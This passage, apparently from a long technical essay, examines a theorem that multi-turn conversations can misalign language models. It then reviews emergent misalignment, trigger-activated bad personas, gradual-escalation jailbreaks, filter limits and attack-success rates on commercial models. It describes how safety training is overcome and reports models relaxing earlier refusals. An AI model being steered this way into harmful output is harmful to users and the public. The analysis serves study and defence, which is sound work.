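The reserve of 3.5 sentences is the most cautious figure in the table. A two-sentence reply with σ² = 50 has a standard deviation of at most 10 in log-odds. At a risk of 2% per reply, the formula gives a reserve of 71, or about seven standard deviations, because Cantelli's inequality holds for distributions of every shape. If the replies' resistance followed a bell curve, about two standard deviations would be enough, and the reserve would shrink to one sentence. Wolf and colleagues remark that for values like these the terms linear in text length outweigh the square-root terms. In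 a conversation, this depends on the number of turns. With their estimates and δ = 0.1, the linear terms are larger only when each reply has more than about 0.56n sentences. The replies here are shorter than that, so the reserve is larger than the linear terms.

The estimate of β′ is a weaker point. In the theorem, β′ describes how strongly sentences written by P₊ point towards P₊. In the experiment, Wolf and colleagues sampled text from P₋, measured how strongly it pointed towards P₋, and drew one line below the resulting curve to get β and another above it to get β′. They also estimated σ² from text by P₋. They measured no well-behaved replies, the text that β′ and σ are supposed to describe.

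A sentence by the rude writer and one by the polite writer can shift the log-odds by very different amounts. Suppose the rude writer produces a polite sentence one time in ten, and the polite writer produces a rude one only one time in a thousand. A rude sentence is then 900 times as likely to come from the rude writer, while a polite sentence is only about ten times as likely to come from the polite writer. On average, each sentence by the rude writer shifts the log-odds by 5.9 towards P₋, and each sentence by the polite writer shifts them by 2.3 towards P₊. The user would then need little rude text to outweigh a polite reply. If we swap the two rates, the averages swap as well, and the user needs much more. So the value of 30 for β′ is a placeholder, and the actual value could be much lower or much higher.

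The estimates are rough in other ways. The experiment scored eight-token continuations, which are shorter than most sentences, and a full sentence would carry at least as much evidence on average. The range for log(1/α) comes from separate fits with a differently trained version of P₋. Elsewhere in the paper, Wolf and colleagues give wider ranges, with β between 5 and 20, σ/β between 0.35 and 1, and β′/β between 2 and 3 instead of 1.5. Using the least favourable end of each range raises the bound for the same five-turn conversation from 7.9 to about 18 sentences per message.

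### Do longer conversations need longer messages?

The published bound on each message contains √n, so it eventually grows with the number of turns. With the values above, it is lowest, at 7.1 sentences, with two turns and reaches almost 20 by 100 turns. This growth would be odd as a description of how models behave, because a customer who makes progress on every turn should be able to write less per message when there are more turns, as long as each message still outweighs the reply to the previous one.

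The growth comes from how the proof allows for unusually firm replies. It sets aside a reserve for each of the n replies, large enough for that reply to be one of the firmest in n/δ. The user must then write enough to cover all n reserves, as though every reply in the same conversation might be exceptionally firm. In practice, a softer reply will often offset an unusually firm one.

A small change to the proof takes this into account. Let Dₖ be the amount by which reply k's resistance exceeds its expected value, given everything that came before. Each Dₖ averages zero whatever the earlier text was, so any two of them are uncorrelated, even though the replies themselves depend on one another. The variance of their sum is therefore the sum of their variances, which is at most nσ²|a| when all replies have |a| sentences. Applying Cantelli's inequality once, to the whole sum, shows that with probability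 at least 1 − δ the total excess is no more than

σ√(n|a|/δ).

This is the size of one reserve in the published proof, but now it covers all n replies together. Divided among n messages, it comes to (σ/β)√(|a|/(nδ)) sentences each, and the bound on a message becomes

(β′/β)|a| + (σ/β)√(|a|/(nδ)) + (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/(nβ) + 1.

The number of turns now appears only in denominators. The change needs no new assumption, because σ-similarity already limits the variance of a reply after any history.

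| Turns | Published bound, sentences per message | With one reserve for all replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 4.2 |

For 100 turns, the total falls from almost 2,000 sentences to about 420.

An early draft of the paper from April 2023, *limitations of alignment in llms* (2023), had no such growth either. It assumed a fixed number c that limits how far any reply can move the log-odds. A message of more than c/β + 1 sentences then gains at least β after the reply, so the result needs no failure probability and the required message length doesn't depend on n. This assumption is much stronger, because c has to cover every reply the model could give, including refusals that the rude writer would almost never produce, and one such refusal can make c enormous. Later versions replaced the cap with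 an average and a variance, which are easier to believe and to estimate. The variance introduced the square root of n, which remains in the version that Wolf and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

### What "limited" means

As the number of turns grows, the improved bound approaches

(β′/β)|a| + 1

sentences per message. This is the floor of the guarantee. The fixed cost of misaligning the model can be spread as thinly as the user likes, but each message has to make up for the model's last reply and spend one sentence on the opening. With the paper's estimates and two-sentence replies, the floor is four sentences. For replies of ten sentences it is 16.

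The theorem therefore guarantees misalignment only when the per-turn limit leaves room for messages that outweigh the model's replies. If β′ is larger than β, as in the paper's estimates, those messages must be longer than the replies. In most chats with an assistant, a person types a line or two and gets several paragraphs back, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The length of the replies matters as much as the length of the messages. In this theory, an assistant that declines in one short sentence is easier to outweigh than one that explains its refusal at length, provided the explanation continues to read like text from P₊.

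A per-turn limit matters only if it is too short for a single prompt to succeed. With the paper's own estimates of β = 20 and log(1/α) = 30, a single prompt needs 1.7 sentences, while each message in a conversation needs at least four. Any limit long enough for Theorem 3 to apply would therefore also allow a two-sentence prompt, which succeeds on its own by Theorem 1. Theorem 3 still holds for these values, but it gives the user no advantage over a single prompt.

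Splitting the text into messages becomes useful when each sentence carries less evidence, because a single prompt then has to be longer. Suppose β is 5, the low end of the reported range, and the ratios β′/β and σ/β stay at 1.5 and 0.35. A single prompt then needs 6.7 sentences, but the floor for a conversation is still four sentences. If the message box accepts six sentences, Theorem 1 no longer guarantees a single message that works, but the improved bound guarantees that a conversation of six turns is enough. The published bound doesn't cover this case, because it never falls below 8.8 sentences for these values. The shop example is similar, because five sentences don't fit into a two-sentence box and two sentences outweigh a refusal.

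Like the length in Theorem 1, all these lengths are sufficient but not known to be necessary. Shorter messages may work because β describes the average sentence drawn from P₋, and a particular sentence can carry far more evidence. They may also work because β′ is the most evidence that well-behaved replies offset per sentence on average, and many replies will offset less.

An operator therefore can't treat the floor as a safe limit on message length. Proving that a per-turn limit protects a model would require bounds in the opposite direction, with a cap on how much evidence any user sentence can add and a minimum that every reply takes back. The one-sentence customer in the shop example fails only because the example fixes these amounts at 2 and 3. The 2023 draft assumed the cap but not the minimum. The published theorem assumes neither, so it gives a length at which the attack is guaranteed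 to work but no length at which the model is guaranteed to be safe.

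## Which assumptions does the guarantee need, and do they hold?

The message lengths above apply only to models that meet the theorem's premises. The guarantee for a single prompt needs three of the five premises, while the one for a conversation needs all five and the limit β′ on how much evidence a polite reply carries on average.

| Premise | In the shop example | Needed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
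| The model is a mixture with α above zero | The rude writer has a fixed share of all transcripts | Both |
| P₋ stays bad after every text | The rude writer never turns polite | Both |
| P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊ | The rude writer's sentences keep adding evidence | Both, in a stronger form for conversations |
| The variance of the evidence is limited | Few refusals are far firmer than the average one | Conversations |
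| Every bad sentence is likelier under P₋ | The polite writer never favours a rude sentence | Conversations |

Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how far real models decompose in this way. Some of the premises are also stricter than the proofs require, so a correct objection to one of them can still leave the theorem mostly intact.

### A fixed share of every text

Any model can be split into two components somehow, which makes the mixture premise look harmless. It becomes demanding once P₋ has to misbehave throughout. A model contains such a component exactly when, for some α above zero,

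P(s) ≥ αP₋(s) for every text s.

If this holds, we can subtract αP₋ from P and rescale the remainder to get P₊, so P₊ adds no further demand.

A text's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability. The inequality means that the model's surprise at any text is at most the rude writer's surprise plus an allowance of log(1/α). In the shop example, this allowance is 6.9 for the whole transcript, however long it is. The first few rude sentences can use up most of it, and after that the model has to predict further rudeness almost as well as the rude writer does.

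The guarantee needs more than a finite probability, although the paper's abstract describes the result as covering "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited". Suppose an assistant makes each sentence rude with a probability of 1%, whatever came before, so that no prompt has any effect on it. Each rude sentence adds 4.6 to the excess surprise, so two of them exceed the allowance of 6.9. A smaller α only delays this, so no α above zero works.

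Real models respond to their history, so suppose a customer can make an assistant rude, but before each reply the assistant has a 1% chance of becoming polite again and staying polite until the customer provokes it. Each further rude reply then adds 0.01 to the excess, and the total passes 6.9 after about 700 replies, so this assistant also breaks the premise. Letting the rude writer produce an occasional polite sentence doesn't help, because the rude writer would have to return to rudeness straight away, whereas the assistant would stay polite.

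The theorem doesn't apply to this assistant, but the assistant still isn't safe. After a long rude history, its next reply is still 99% likely to be rude, so its expected score can fall to −0.78, just above the rude writer's −0.8. If the return chance were 50%, the expected score would stay above zero whatever the customer wrote.

In a short conversation, a small return chance barely matters. Ten turns at 1% each add 0.1 to the excess surprise, whereas one sentence from the customer adds 2 to the log-odds. A finite context window also limits the length of a conversation, and Wolf and colleagues note that one can restrict the theory to texts that fit in the window. The objection is therefore strongest against predictions of lasting misbehaviour in long sessions.

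### A component that never improves

The second premise requires P₋ to have an expected score of at most γ after every possible text. Hardly any source of text would satisfy this premise if we took it literally. For example, if a rude transcript ended with the first half of a railway timetable, even the rude writer would probably continue with departure times, which are neither rude nor polite.

The theorem needs some condition of this kind. For example, suppose an assistant opens one chat in five with an insult and is civil from then on. Its ill-behaved component is as bad as possible when there is no text, but no prompt can misalign the assistant, because any message from the customer takes it past the only point at which it insults anyone.

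But the proof uses the premise only once, for the text before the scored reply. Most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ carry enough evidence, so P₋ only has to remain bad after most of the text drawn from it. That is much easier to believe than the published condition. Conversations need a stronger assumption, because the history also contains the model's polite replies. In the shop example, the rude writer has to be someone who writes an assistant that politely refuses six times and then turns rude.

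### Evidence that never runs out

Distinguishability requires every further sentence from P₋ to add a minimum amount of evidence. This may not hold, because P₊ also adapts to the preceding text. After ten rude lines, P₊, the polite writer, might assign a high probability to an eleventh, which would make it hard to tell apart from P₋.

If that happened, though, both writers would be producing rude text and the model would be misaligned whatever their weights. We can turn this reply into a proof that a single misaligning prompt exists without any assumption about distinguishability. Let P₋ write n sentences, and measure at each step how far the model's prediction of the next sentence diverges from P₋'s. By the chain rule, these n divergences add up to the average excess surprise at the whole text, which the mixture premise limits to log(1/α). At least one of them is therefore no larger than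 log(1/α)/n. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that if the divergence is D, the two expected scores differ by at most √(2D). So there is a text of fewer than n sentences after which the model's expected score is within

√(2 log(1/α)/n)

of P₋'s, which is at most γ.

For the shop assistant and a margin of 0.1, this argument requires a prompt of about 1,400 sentences, compared with six when every sentence adds 2 to the log-odds. A misaligning prompt exists in both cases, and distinguishability determines how long it has to be.

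The argument doesn't extend to conversations, where the polite replies reduce the log-odds after each message. The user can't be sure of offsetting this reduction unless each sentence adds a minimum amount of evidence. Theorem 3 assumes that a bad sentence restores this minimum, and Wolf and colleagues tested that assumption on an example. On neutral text, the divergence between their two models was lower than usual, but one bad sentence brought it back up to about 20.

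### The two conditions for conversations

The variance condition limits how much replies differ in firmness. Refusals could easily violate it because they are often formulaic, and the polite writer may use a stock phrase that the rude writer almost never uses. If such a phrase appears in 1% of polite replies and subtracts 100 from the log-odds, it alone produces a variance of about 99, about twice the 50 that Wolf and colleagues measured on ill-behaved text.

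The theorem allows for some probability of failure, so it can accommodate rare replies of this kind. The customer could count a conversation as a failure if the phrase appears, which would happen in about 5% of five-turn conversations. If the phrase appears in most refusals, the customer can't do this. The phrase would then raise β′, and the guarantee would require much longer messages.

The last premise is that every bad sentence is more likely under P₋ than under P₊, whatever came before. This is almost certainly false as stated. For example, "You should have read the instructions" is slightly rude, but a polite writer may well use it more often than a rude one, who would put the point more crudely.

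The proof needs only one suitable sentence at the start of each message, and the user chooses it. If bad sentences have a higher total probability under P₋ than under P₊, at least one of them must be more probable under P₋ individually. The premise could therefore be that this total is higher under P₋, which is reasonable to assume of an ill-behaved component.

### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues approximated P₋ and P₊ by training copies of Llama models on short statements that display bad or good behaviour, respectively. For 100 behaviours, they then classified statements as bad or good according to which copy gave them the higher probability. Accuracy was typically above 95%.

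For the main experiment, a badly behaved copy of Llama 2 13B chat wrote ten texts of at least ten sentences each. The researchers gave each text to the unmodified chat model, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 32 replies at each step. They classified the replies by hand, judging only the first sentence of each, as in the theory. After one sentence of the text, all the replies were still good. The model became misaligned after about three sentences, or about one more when the input began with Llama's default aligning prompt, which instructs the model to behave well.

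The chat model's predictions also converged on those of the bad copy as the text grew longer. The divergence between the two fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) from its starting value and β from its slope. The ratio of these estimates was three sentences, close to the length that misaligned the model.

These experiments support the theory for long prompts. They don't test the theorem about conversations, because the bad copy wrote all the text in advance, so there were no replies from the chat model in it that could pull the log-odds back.

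The bounded-surprise reading of the mixture premise also suggests that α, the prior weight of P₋, is much smaller than Wolf and colleagues estimated. If the divergence starts at L and falls in a straight line to zero over three sentences, its first three values are L, 2L/3 and L/3, which add up to 2L. In a mixture this sum can't exceed log(1/α), so log(1/α) must be at least 2L, twice the published estimate. For β = 20, raising log(1/α) from 30 to 60 would increase the single-prompt guarantee from 1.7 to 3.2 sentences.

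There is a larger discrepancy between two of the experiments. The researchers prepared the statements in two text formats, and the chat model resisted bad text in one format but not in the other. They measured β = 20 in the format where it resisted, using the chat model as P₊. They demonstrated misalignment in the other format, treating the same chat model as the whole mixture. But if the model's predictions differ from a bad copy's by 20 per sentence, two sentences already produce an excess surprise of 40, which is more than an allowance of 30. So the chat model can't contain the bad copy from the first experiment with any weight close to the published estimates, though it may well contain something like the bad copy from the second.

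### Does alignment training make bad behaviour easier to reach?

Developers commonly align models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of replies people prefer. When Wolf and colleagues repeated their experiment with the original Llama 2 13B, which had not had this training, they estimated that β was between 1 and 2. The chat model's β was about five times as large. They conjecture that RLHF reduces the prior weight of bad behaviour but also makes that behaviour more distinguishable.

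A plausible mechanism is that, as training removes rude sentences from the well-behaved component P₊, any rude sentence that remains becomes stronger evidence for P₋. If P₊ becomes 2.7 times less likely to write the sentences that P₋ writes, β goes up by 1.

The required length is roughly log(1/α)/β, so it grows as α falls and shrinks as β rises. A fivefold increase in β would offset a drop in α from one in a thousand to one in a quadrillion. A model could therefore become much less likely to misbehave unprompted without requiring any more text to misalign.

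The evidence for the conjecture is thin, though. Wolf and colleagues tested the chat model using chat markers, which have no special meaning to a model without chat training, so they used a different text format for the original model. Some of the fivefold difference may come from the format, since it determined whether the chat model became misaligned at all. They also tested only two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, on a single pair of models, and they leave the question open.

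### Do models contain personas?

Wolf and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using only the internal activations of Llama models could separate good statements from bad ones for most of 100 behaviours, with an average accuracy of about 95%. The models therefore clearly represent the difference. Wolf and colleagues derive a mixture from this separation, but only for a single next token, whereas the premise concerns the probability of whole texts.

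Better evidence comes from research on "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. For example, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on incorrect car-maintenance advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into about two million simpler features, then compared those features before and after the harmful training.

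Ten features most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, and the researchers named the most effective one "toxic persona". Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed the misbehaviour. Training on about 200 harmless examples also restored a model that insecure code had misaligned.

We would expect these results if GPT-4o already contained something like P₋ with a small weight. Wang and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on text from before GPT-4o's alignment, so the feature probably didn't come from the bad advice. The harmful training would have raised α and the harmless examples lowered it again. Bigelow and colleagues treat changes to activations the same way, although such changes had no clear effect in some of the models they tried.

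However, Wang and colleagues changed the model's weights and activations, and didn't test whether a user's messages could activate the persona. A feature that can be strengthened gradually also differs considerably from a component that misbehaves after every text. Their experiments show that many kinds of bad behaviour share a cause, as the theory requires, but not that the model's surprise at misbehaviour is bounded.

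Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, did test the effect of text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers written in a particular character, such as an evil or an excessively agreeable one. In one experiment, half of the examples showed the bad character after a short trigger, and the other half showed normal behaviour without it. The trained models behaved almost normally without the trigger and showed the trait much more strongly with it. In another experiment, prompts that matched a model's trained-in character made the model more likely to produce forbidden content, even without a trigger.

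A model can therefore look well-behaved even though a few words can bring out a bad character. In the theory's terms, α is small and those words have a very high likelihood ratio. But Su and colleagues had trained the character into the model themselves, and ordinary models may not contain one that is as easy to activate. The theorem about conversations also requires evidence to build up over several sentences, whereas this trigger works like a switch. And the evil character was weaker than the others on topics outside its training, so even deliberately training a model to be bad may not produce a component that is bad after every text.

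### Harmless-looking messages

Most of the text in the proof's messages would read like misbehaviour, but the text of real attacks often doesn't. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called Crescendo, which starts with a benign conversation and gradually steers it towards harmful output.

The log-odds equation allows for this, since even mild messages can be evidence for P₋. Such attacks could also work without P₋. Zhang and colleagues attribute their success to abilities that make chat models useful: accumulating context, inferring what the user wants and acting on it. If the earlier messages make a dangerous request look legitimate, the well-behaved component, P₊, may answer it. The theory allows this because it doesn't require P₊ to behave well after every text. The attack would then work without a shift in the weights, and the lengths in Theorem 3 would be irrelevant to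 how much the attacker must write.

Current tests don't clearly separate the two explanations. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports safety scores that stay steady for three or four turns and then drop sharply, as they would if the log-odds had crossed zero. But the scores would follow the same pattern if many of the dialogues reached their harmful request around that point.

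Li and colleagues tested seven models and found that histories that escalated were more successful than histories of the same volume that didn't. This is evidence against the idea that volume alone weakens a model's safety training. It fits the mixture theory, in which a sentence counts only for the evidence it carries, but the escalating histories may also have been more successful because they made the final request look more legitimate.

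### Filters and other theoretical limits

The theorems apply to the output of a model with fixed weights and nothing else controlling it. They don't cover methods that adjust a model's activations while it runs, and Wolf and colleagues see this as a reason to develop such methods.

The analysis does cover one external check, in which the operator draws n replies and a perfect scorer picks the best. The user then needs (log n)/β more sentences. In the shop example, the customer would need only 2.3 extra sentences if the operator chose from 100 replies. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that can reject every candidate and send a fixed apology instead, because the customer then no longer sees text drawn from P.

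*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that some models can't be made safe by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that take a set amount of computing time to open. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read a harmful request inside, but a faster filter can't tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt.

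This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, but it doesn't need a mixture, a persona or a long history. It is a worst-case result about a model built for the proof, which may behave in contrived ways. It shows that no fast prompt filter can protect every possible model, but a filter could still work well for a particular one.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that common alignment methods make harmful outputs less likely but leave all of them possible. This idea is closer to the mixture premise, but it is still weaker than what Wolf and colleagues assume. Every harmful sentence can remain possible while long runs of them become too improbable for any fixed α, as with the assistant that is rude at random 1% of the time.

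Dutt and colleagues also put several kinds of filter around current models and gave the filters more and more queries. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. They interpret this as a sign that some harm will always remain.

Their measurements allow a simpler explanation, because they identified harmful output by keywords. A safe answer about a cyberattack can contain the same words as a dangerous one, so the measured rate could level off above zero even if no harmful answers were left. The mixture theory doesn't predict a plateau for a perfect scorer. If each reply has a probability w of being harmful, all n candidates are harmful with probability wⁿ, which is about 0.1% for w = 0.5 and n = 10. So a plateau would have to come from scoring errors or from prompts to which nearly every reply counts as harmful.

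## How often do such conversations succeed against current models?

The theorems concern what some conversation could do to an idealised model, not how often a real attempt will succeed. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of test goals for which a judge rules that the model produced the forbidden content. In tests by Zhang and colleagues alone, the rate ranges from under 1% to 99%, depending on the model and the attack. Testers also count successes in different ways, so a rate means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had and who judged the replies.

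### Human testers in 2024

In 2024, researchers still tested most defences with automated attacks that used a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead had experienced people chat with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. The testers tried to get the models to comply with 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that models should refuse. Up to three testers had 30 minutes each to work on a request, and both human reviewers and GPT-4o had to confirm a success.

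| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack. That is true of LAT and CYGNET, but human attackers succeeded only 52% of the time against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The 0% success rates for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt.

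The human testers had other advantages besides extra turns. They could change the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, and they could return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently. Li, Han and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison with the programs. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but the study had no group of testers restricted to a single message, so it doesn't show how much the extra turns contributed.

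The researchers published 537 successful conversations with 2,912 user messages, about 5.4 per conversation. Other groups have since built programs that write such conversations, and tested them on commercial models as well as small open ones. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tried the human-written conversations on GPT-5. One automated judge counted 8.7% as successes and another counted 42.2%. Even a perfect judge would not show how well people can attack GPT-5, because the people who wrote these messages had adapted them to the replies of other models.

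### Conversations that had already worked

Song and colleagues built a much larger collection, with 10,389 conversations for 2,665 distinct goals. Each conversation is a script of two to six user messages that stay the same whatever the model replies. Programs wrote most of the scripts, and the researchers accepted a new one only if it succeeded in at least three quarters of its trials against a panel of open models and judges. The collection's success rates therefore measure how often attacks that have already worked also work in other settings, and a newly written attack would succeed less often.

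On GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, 75% of the scripts succeeded on the first attempt according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and 80% according to a small GPT model. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rates were 83% and 27%, respectively.

People then graded a sample of the replies. They agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of the replies from GPT-4.1 mini but on only 13% of those from the DeepSeek model, where the judge missed most of the harmful ones. Llama Guard instead flagged 60% of the DeepSeek replies that people considered harmless. A judge that works well on one model can fail on another, so a ranking of models based on a single judge may partly reflect that judge's mistakes.

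For larger models, the researchers wrote 880 new scripts, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as the practice target. On GPT-5, these scripts succeeded 32% of the time according to Llama Guard and 55% according to the GPT judge. The two judges' success rates for GPT-5 differed far more on an older collection called CoSafe, at 0.6% and 51.9%.

Song and colleagues also compared conversations with single messages that another program wrote for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened with more turns. In the categories where single messages did worst, six-message conversations raised the success rate by up to 45 percentage points. But the conversations, unlike the single messages, had been selected for success.

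A smaller experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took 50 new goals and had their programs write conversations for them without further training.

| Model | Original request, one message | 2–6 messages | 7–10 messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Here the shorter conversations gain 3 to 13 points over single messages, and the longer ones do better on two models and worse on the third. The single messages were also plain requests, with no attempt to get around a refusal, so some of the gain may come from using an attack at all, whether it takes one message or six.

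### Five attacks under the same rules

Unlike the attacks in these collections, many attack programs can react to the model's replies. Zhang and colleagues ran five published programs on 159 HarmBench goals. At first, each program kept its original settings and its own judge, with up to 50 exchanges per goal (an exchange is one message to the model and its reply, including any that the program later discards). They then limited every program to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

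The results for GPT-5 were as follows, with the averages calculated from the published rates.

| Exchanges per goal | Who must confirm a success | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 50 | The attack's own judge | 24% | 81% | 54% |
| Up to 10 | The attack's own judge | 15% | 65% | 37% |
| Up to 50 | All three judges | 12% | 38% | 23% |
| Up to 10 | All three judges | 8% | 25% | 15% |

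The average falls from 54% to 15% although the model, the goals and the basic attack methods stay the same. The ranking also changes under the strictest rules, with the first attack falling to third, the second falling to last, and the last rising to second. When a paper compares its new attack with older ones under looser rules, any advantage it reports may therefore come from a larger search or a more lenient judge.

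Changing only the judges lowered one attack's measured success rate on GPT-5 from 71% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge developed for a particular attack tends to overrate it. Requiring three judges to agree can underrate attacks, because a single judge that misses real successes lowers every attack's rate. The 15% reflects a stricter standard than the 54%, but we don't know whether it is closer to what a careful person would find.

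They then combined parts of two attacks and ran the result against 21 models, with a controlled budget and one judge. It succeeded on 18% of goals against Claude Haiku 4.5, 25% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39% against GPT-5, 64% against Gemini 3 Pro and 99% against Ministral 3 8B, a small open model from Mistral. For the commercial models, these rates may reflect the provider's filters as well as the model. With 159 goals, a rate of 25% has a margin of error of about seven points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

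A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. The two original attacks had success rates of 3% and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same goals and the same judge, so testing only the first would have made the model look almost immune.

### How retries raise the rate

*CoFiBreak* (2026) measured a 13.2% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 on HarmBench. A program trained only against a small Llama model wrote the conversations, and the researchers replayed them unchanged on newer commercial models. The formula for the customer who kept opening new chats, 1 − (1 − p)^K, gives the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each has probability p of success. For p = 13.2% and ten attempts, that chance is 76%.

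| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts, measured | Ten attempts, by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 52.8% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some goals are much harder than others. Suppose a model always refuses half of the goals and complies with the other half 26.4% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is still 13.2%, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds on only 48% of the goals. The ten-attempt rate therefore can't be calculated from the one-attempt rate alone, and a report needs to give both.

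Extra attempts don't misalign the model in Wolf and colleagues' sense, because they don't change its expected behaviour score. The one-attempt rate is an average, so it may include some conversations after which nearly every reply would be harmful. Finding them would require sampling many replies to the same final message, because a single reply can't show whether a history reliably misaligns the model or produced a harmful reply by chance.

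*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that retries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes and its errors are independent. Over ten harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success is 18%. If the judge reads all five replies in each of ten conversations, and all are harmless, that chance rises to 64%.

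Real judges can be much less accurate than that. Nguyen and colleagues tested single-message attacks on three small open models. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the content of the replies. The researchers looked at 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

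Some studies use a different denominator. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides successes by attempts, and at least four of five judges must confirm each success. Its most successful type of attack scored 8.5% on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. These rates are lower than the ones above, but they don't measure the share of goals an attacker could eventually reach. If every goal took exactly ten attempts and only the last one worked, the rate would be 10% per attempt and 100% per goal.

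### Which reply counts

Some tests grade only the last reply in a conversation, so they miss the ones where only an earlier reply was a success. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) measured how many they miss by grading every reply in conversations from several attacks. For one attack on HarmBench, 31% of the conversations that had succeeded at some point ended with a reply that the same judge did not count as a success. For another attack, it was 8%. Grading only the last reply fits the theorem better, since its guarantee covers only the reply to the final message. But an earlier harmful reply still matters to someone worried about dangerous instructions, even if the model later refuses.

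The opposite problem arises when a success on any turn counts, because the first turn has no history. In *PsychJail* (2026), the attacker had up to five turns, but the median success came on the first, and the mean was between 1.2 and 1.4 for each of the four target models. Most of this multi-turn success rate therefore comes from single messages. Even a success on the fourth turn may be due more to having another attempt than to the three earlier exchanges. Separating the two effects requires experiments that vary the history.

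### Anthropic's own tests

Developers can test a model with and without its surrounding safeguards, which outsiders usually can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports such tests. The two products use the same model with different safeguards. For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

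The card gives these pass rates for two subjects, with and without the claude.ai system prompt.

| Test | Model alone | With the claude.ai system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child safety, single messages | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

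A conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single message does, so a difference between their results is not necessarily an effect of history. If a model handled each message appropriately 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 60% of ten-message conversations. The conversations also have their own grading rules for each subject, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across subjects. Not every failure is a successful attack. In the self-harm tests, the simulated user may be a person in distress, and a reply can fail because it offers poor support.

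Anthropic found that the model's results were similar overall to those of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but worse for surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Its reviewers wrote that the model sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn" as a conversation went on, though such lapses weren't pervasive. They are worth following up because, under the mixture theory, an earlier refusal should make the next one more likely.

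All of these tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, such as real-time checks for harmful content. The pass rates therefore describe only the model and, in the last column, its system prompt, so a customer of the full service might see fewer failures. The card also reports a test of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards by the company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker held conversations about 100 harmful and 100 dual-use requests. The attacker obtained useful information for two of the dual-use requests and none of the harmful ones. This result is much better, but it covers one subject and one attacker, and it doesn't separate the safeguards' effect from the model's.

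Reports on earlier models describe little change from one version to the next. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, and rated Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 on its safety tests overall. Anthropic also revises the tests as attacks evolve. It updated the surveillance conversations for Sonnet 5 and replaced the influence-campaign conversations for Fable 5.1. These revisions keep the tests relevant but make a long-term trend hard to establish.

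### Turns are not lengths

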